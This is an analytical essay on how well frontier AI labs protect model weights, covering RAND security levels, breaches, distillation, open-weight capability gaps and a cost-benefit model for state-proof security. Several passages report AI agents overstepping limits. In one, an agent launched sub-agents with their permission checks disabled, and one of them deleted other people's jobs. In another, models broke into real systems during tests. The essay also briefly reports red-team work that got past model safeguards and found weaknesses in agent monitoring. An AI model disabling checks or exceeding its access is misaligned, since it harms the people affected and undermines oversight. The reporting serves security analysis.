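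### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A company's statements about its own security are most believable when they are unflattering. Reassuring statements are harder to assess, partly because a company can be wrong about its own controls. For example, Anthropic revealed in August that it had accidentally switched off its bioweapon filters for all traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback. The filters stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The mistake also switched off the logging that would have revealed the missing filters, according to ai.rud.is.

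The case shows that a control on a company's list can be inactive for eleven months. Those filters were unrelated to weight storage, and Anthropic's later review of the conversations found no worrying misuse. But egress limits and location rules could also fail unnoticed, for example when an engineer adds a temporary exception and forgets to remove it.

An audit by outsiders with access can catch this. The certificates that business customers usually ask for, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, provide only partial assurance. Their auditors check that the company has sensible procedures and follows them, but don't try to break into the systems that store the model weights, which a test of SL3 would require. Anthropic says only that it has tried to align its programme broadly with these standards.

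A better example comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test of the weight store, with the results published at least in outline, would be more useful than all the descriptions of controls. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review its risk reports with almost nothing redacted, though they would only read about the security, not test it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can ask for such a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

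Breaches are the most concrete evidence of how secure the labs are, though each one tests only the systems that the intruder reached. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). A team of three is closer to RAND's second class of attacker than to its fourth, so the break-in is a bad sign for whatever systems they entered, but it isn't evidence that they could have taken the weights.

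Anthropic's record is similar. In April 2026 contractors at its data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, and had access for about two weeks. This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported at the time. Anthropic says that it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, and that nobody reached the weights. The response was fast, but in two weeks an intruder who did reach the weights could copy a 2 TB model seven times at 100 Mbit/s.

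Incidents involving Anthropic's AI agents have also exposed gaps in its monitoring. One employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Staff noticed that the jobs had disappeared, but no alarm had alerted them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that in July the company reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A wrong setting at an outside supplier had given the models internet access. thezvi says Anthropic discovered these cases only when it reviewed old records after a similar incident at OpenAI.

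None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and a company that discloses its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them. But in several of them, a setting was wrong for weeks or months before anyone noticed, which is long enough for a thief who needs only days to exploit it.

Anthropic is probably between SL2 and SL3. It has several controls that go beyond SL2, such as egress limits and approval by a second person, but it doesn't claim to stop the insiders that SL3 covers. OpenAI is probably in the same range, though this is less certain. Both can probably keep out most criminals who lack unusual AI tools or inside help, but neither has given outsiders reason to believe it could keep out a state determined to get its weights.

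### Google, xAI and the Chinese labs

The December reports rate only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may be better protected than either, because it has defended itself against state hackers since 2009 and depends less on other companies' staff, as it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. But it is much larger, so more people may have some route to its systems, and Linwei Ding took documents from it for about a year. Nobody outside Google can say whether its advantages outweigh these risks, and the recommendations in its framework don't show what it has built.

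xAI promises only to stop motivated non-state attackers. Its lawsuit against a former engineer provides a little more evidence, since the engineer reportedly had access across all of the company's systems. If that is accurate, xAI in 2025 lacked the separation between systems that RAND expects well below the level needed against a state. The company has had time to change this since.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish many of their best weights, which no longer need to be kept secret after release. They still have unreleased models, training data and users' conversations to protect. DeepSeek's exposed database suggests that its basic security was poor in January 2025, though one mistake at a fast-growing company is weak evidence. Chinese labs also face different likely attackers. American intelligence agencies have good reason to be interested in them, and their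 own government may be able to demand the weights without any hacking.

### Whether a lab should move first

thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing more than it had to, but considers it unacceptable to leave states out of scope for a model as strong as Model 2. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She sees a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security, as Faisal reports. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist help with the labs, according to Mehta.

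Anthropic says it is investing heavily to meet the bar that no developer now meets. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. Hiring people who have run or caught spies should help most against employees recruited by foreign states, the threat that ASL-3 covers least.

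Anthropic's other defence is that one company can't reduce the overall risk on its own. This is a better argument against pausing development, which would let competitors catch up, than against improving security. If Anthropic secures its weights, a thief has to steal from another lab, which protects the public only if that lab's model is less dangerous. This is true by definition when the lab improving its security has the strongest model in the world, so the leading lab can protect the public most by acting alone. If a lab's competitors have equally strong models and weaker security, the public benefits little until they improve their security too.

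A legal requirement for every frontier developer would deal with this problem, and Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. Neuberger and Anthropic therefore both want outside rules. But she also complains about what the labs are spending now, and Anthropic's policy commits it to no more than ASL-3 while it waits for those rules.

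## How much protection is worth its cost

No frontier developer has shown that it can keep out a determined state, and doing so would cost a great deal. The case for paying for state-proof security, which means roughly RAND's SL5, rests on five claims:

1. A thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.
2. The theft would give the thief something that rivals could not soon get another way.
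3. Capable states will try to steal frontier models and, at present levels of security, will succeed.
4. A developer can protect a model strongly while people still use it every day.
5. The work has to start now, because buildings and hardware take years.

The first four all have to be true for the spending to make sense. The last only affects its timing.

### Running a model without safeguards

Some developers publish strong models that lack effective safeguards, so we can see what such models do without waiting for a theft. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is an open-weight model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards,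 though more sophisticated ones might have worked, and the team published the work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But a developer can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model by closing their account.

The attacks are also cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

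The claim about safeguards is very well supported. However, a thief can download GLM-5.3 instead of stealing a model, so a theft adds only the harm that the thief could not have done with the best model already available.

### What a thief gains over waiting

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a broad index of AI ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

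The gap in hacking ability looks larger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source and date | Ability compared | Gap |
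|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |

These measurements use different tests and don't show a clear trend. AISI's gap was six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed, while Epoch AI's overall gap had widened slightly. Someone who steals a model already on sale gains roughly three to seven months over someone who waits for a comparable model to be free to download.

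CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is evidence against *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), which argued in June that there was little point in restricting access to models that are good at hacking because open-weight models had caught up. If they had, there would also be little point in protecting such models from theft.

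A few months can also matter a lot. In the about five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the time Fasano and colleagues were writing, defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who had the model in April could have attacked while most of those flaws were still open. A company that just wants a good chatbot to sell would gain much less from the same five months.

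### Distillation as an alternative to theft

A rival that doesn't want to wait or steal can distill a closed model. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises an advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies say that the companies took billions of tokens from American models and that Moonshot AI used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax, another of the six, reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

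Distillation is hard to spot when a company spreads it across many accounts. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months.

It is less clear how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Moonshot AI credits K3's gains to its own architecture, and K3.1 Pro improved again after American labs had tightened their defences. This suggests the gains may not have depended on distillation, but the company could have got around those defences or used answers it had collected earlier. The agencies' counts of the answers a company collected don't show how much those answers improved its model.

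Anthropic argued in July that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. The measured gaps are consistent with this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company content to stay a few months behind can therefore use distillation instead of breaking in to steal a model. Theft makes more sense for someone who needs to catch up completely, or who wants a model that isn't on sale.

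### Unreleased models

Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that models spend months inside the company before release, so a state that wants to lead rather than follow has to steal the internal version. Suppose a model spends three months inside the company and open-weight developers take another three to match it after release. Someone who steals it on the first day gets a six-month head start. Raschka's figures leave out the months before release because they count from when a closed model goes on sale.

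Some models are used only inside the company that built them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, though its staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, and it was a smaller advance than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Even so, a thief would get a tool that Anthropic uses to build its next model.

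A stolen model falls behind as the developer keeps improving its own. The thief also needs chips to run it. Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Stealing a model avoids the need for chips to train it, but a state that wanted to run thousands of copies as AI researchers would still need a lot of computing power.

The claim that theft gives rivals something special is fairly weak for a model that has been on sale for months, but strong for an unreleased model that speeds up research. A lab with a limited security budget should therefore protect unreleased models of this kind first.

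### Whether a state would bother

Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, using chips that export controls are meant to keep from America's adversaries. On RAND's scale, an OC4 operation costs at most about a hundredth as much, so theft is far cheaper than training if an OC4 operation is enough to steal the weights. An OC5 operation can cost as much as the training run. If a state needs one to steal the weights, distillation looks much more attractive, and so does training its own model if it can get the chips.

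Security therefore doesn't have to be unbeatable to deter a state. The price comparison is rough, since states can reuse hacking tools. Moving from SL3 to SL4 may prevent more thefts than moving from SL4 to SL5, because the first step makes the cheap option fail.

The September advisory doesn't establish what China's government intends. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred that the government knew about the distillation, without presenting direct evidence that it did. But intelligence services have stolen less valuable secrets from technology companies for decades, and Anthropic says it can't stop the best of them. States will very likely try to steal from frontier AI developers, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are to succeed.

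### Protecting a file that is always in use

Some critics think that no developer can keep a constantly used file from the most capable states for years, and that developers should plan for its theft instead. Suppose a lab wants an 80% chance of keeping a model from being stolen for two years while three states independently try to steal it. Each state's chance of success must stay below about 4% a year (1 − 0.8^(1/6)). This is very demanding, because every repair, software update and new serving site gives the states another opening.

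The target is easier to meet if the lab needs to protect the weights for less time. Two years after training, people will probably be able to download a better model for free. If the risk of theft is a constant 20% per year, the chance of theft within the first six months is only about 11%. But the lab will have trained a new model by then, and an intruder who is still in the network can take that one too.

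"Daily use" also covers both internal research and commercial service. A lab can keep a research model on an isolated network and let a few hundred staff use it. RAND's top level for protecting research ideas would allow staff no exceptions to the rules, even when systems were down. A lab might tolerate such outages in its own research, but a company that sells its model around the clock from many data centres can't. Strong protection in daily use is therefore plausible for internal models but doubtful, with present hardware, for commercial ones.

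Planning for theft is worthwhile in any case, because open-weight models will soon spread the same abilities. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms would use the new model to find and fix flaws. This works for software but much less well for biology, where Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Planning can't adequately limit the harm from that kind of theft, so a lab has to prevent the theft or avoid giving the model such abilities.

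### Starting years early

The SL5 draft assumes that a lab must plan its buildings, chips and vetted staff years ahead. According to RAND, the isolated buildings at its top security level also need specialised construction, official accreditation and possibly government help.

A lab could build the wrong protections, because the draft still has no figure for how much data may leave the protected area, and chips may change a great deal by 2029. Open-weight models could also catch up, in which case the lab would have spent heavily to protect models no better than those anyone can download.

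This is a good argument against building everything now, but not against planning. For a small part of the cost, a lab can choose a site with room for guards and shielding, start talking to chipmakers, and begin vetting staff. That money is lost if the threat turns out to be smaller, but if the threat is real, a lab that has done nothing will be years behind in preparing for it.

### If the ideas leak anyway

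A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the methods used to train them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year. A rival that learns the methods gains this improvement without doing the research.

RAND consulted 20 experts for its July 2026 report on protecting such ideas and listed 44 ways the ideas can leak. Most also apply to weights. Six are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The experts rated some of the 44 as feasible even for amateurs. RAND also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important ideas are simple enough to give away in a phone call.

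RAND's five levels for ideas show what it would take to stop this:

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection on important computers | Very small |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices, screening of new staff | Noticeable |
| 4 | Shielded rooms, strict travel rules, staff reporting their relationships | Severe |
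| 5 | No remote work, nobody in two top compartments, living quarters on site | Extreme |

Many researchers would resign rather than move into the living quarters. A lab will therefore probably protect its ideas less well than its weights. RAND gives the example of a lab that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

Guarding weights more closely than training methods makes sense if the likely thief is short of chips. Stolen weights work straight away, whereas a method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group can do little with a better way of training a trillion-parameter model, but a large state can use it for that model and every later one. Leaked methods therefore reduce the value of guarding weights against a large state. Guarding them is still worth something, because without the weights the state has to train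 the model itself, and because an intruder may be able to work out some of the methods from stolen weights.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures were worth their cost. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be very costly.

### A break-even example

Security is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

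cost < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

*p*₀ is the chance of theft without the extra security, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *L* is the loss if the theft happens. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose better security would lower a state's chance of stealing a lab's newest model from 30% to 10%. It would cost the lab $300 million for buildings, equipment and staff, plus $700 million in sales lost to competitors because the model would come out later. A theft would cost the lab $2 billion. The lab should spend at most 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million, on the security, so it turns down the $1 billion project.

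The lab's accounts leave out harm to everyone else. Suppose a stolen model has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that costs the public $500 billion. This adds $5 billion to the expected loss from a theft, and the project becomes worth its cost. But a thief who fails at this lab may steal an equally good model from another. If that happens half the time, preventing the theft here avoids only half the public harm.

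| Losses counted | Loss avoided per theft prevented | Worth spending up to |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own | $2 billion | $400 million |
| The lab's and the public's | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Both, if half the thieves succeed elsewhere | $4.5 billion | $900 million |

In the last case, a lab would be right not to spend $1 billion on its own, even if it cared about the public as much as itself.

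The answer depends heavily on the 1% chance of disaster. If the chance is 0.1%, the public's expected loss falls to $500 million and the project isn't worth $1 billion, even if every lab is secure. People who think the next models could help kill millions of people will therefore disagree about SL5 with people who see them as useful office software, even if they agree on everything about the technology.

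### Whether careful labs would lose the race

Delaney and Acharya warn that companies with weaker security might reach the most powerful AI first. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out the lead. With a 30% chance of theft, its expected lead is 6 × 0.7, or 4.2 months. If the security above cuts that chance to 10% but delays the lab by one month, the expected lead rises to 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 months. If the delay is two months, the expected lead falls to 3.6 months, and even perfect security with that delay would leave only 4.

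The objection about speed holds only for security that is slow and clumsy. A lab that wants to keep its lead should therefore work as hard on making the protected system pleasant to use as on making it hard to break into.

If a rule covered every leading developer, a thief couldn't move on to a less careful lab, and customers would have fewer faster-moving competitors to switch to. In the example, if the rule cut the lost sales from $700 million to $200 million, the security would cost $500 million and prevent $1.4 billion in expected losses. The lab would still object because its own benefit is only $400 million, so a voluntary agreement might not last.

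A domestic security rule wouldn't bind developers abroad, which limits how much delay it can reasonably impose. If a foreign rival is only a few months behind, a rule that slows every domestic lab by a year would eliminate the lead that the security was meant to protect.

### Who should pay

Public money alone would be a poor answer in this example. To persuade the lab to act, a government would have to pay the missing $600 million. If half the thieves then went elsewhere, the public would get only $500 million worth of protection. A government should set the common rule first and then decide what to pay for.

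The best candidates for government funding are security measures that no single lab has a reason to buy. Delaney and Acharya mention fixing bugs in free software that the whole industry uses, which every company would rather leave to another. Similarly, a lab that paid for the design of a secure AI chip would benefit all the chipmaker's customers. Governments also have knowledge that labs can't buy, such as which methods foreign spies are currently using. Delaney and Acharya want governments to share this knowledge, test labs with simulated state attacks and help put SL5 into practice.

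Guards, buildings and staff at a particular lab protect that company's product. A company that profits from a dangerous model should normally pay to keep it safe, as a chemical plant pays for its own fences. A subsidy makes sense if the government wants much more protection than the rules require, for instance because it uses the model for defence.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The example also leaves out a drawback that is hard to put in dollars. Delaney and Acharya support stronger security, but they worry that the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers of internal models. Isolated buildings and strict limits on who can see what could make those dangers even harder to see. At RAND's fourth level for ideas, the lab reviews what its staff publish and sets rules for their use of social media. An employee who thought the company was hiding a dangerous test result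 would find it harder to tell anyone.

Security can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford SL5, they may be the only ones allowed to build the strongest models. A government that vets their staff and guards their buildings would gain a lot of influence over how they use those models, and might prefer to keep the public out of those decisions.

A lab can keep a model's weights secret and still publish what the model can do, how it behaves in safety tests and how the company uses it, leaving out details that would help a thief. Delaney and Acharya want the government to require more openness about internal models and to test them earlier. RAND's second level for ideas already includes protection for whistleblowers, and labs should keep a route to an independent body open at the higher levels too.

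Outside testers are a harder case because each person given access is another potential insider threat, even without a copy of the weights. Someone outside both the lab and the agency that guards it should choose the testers.
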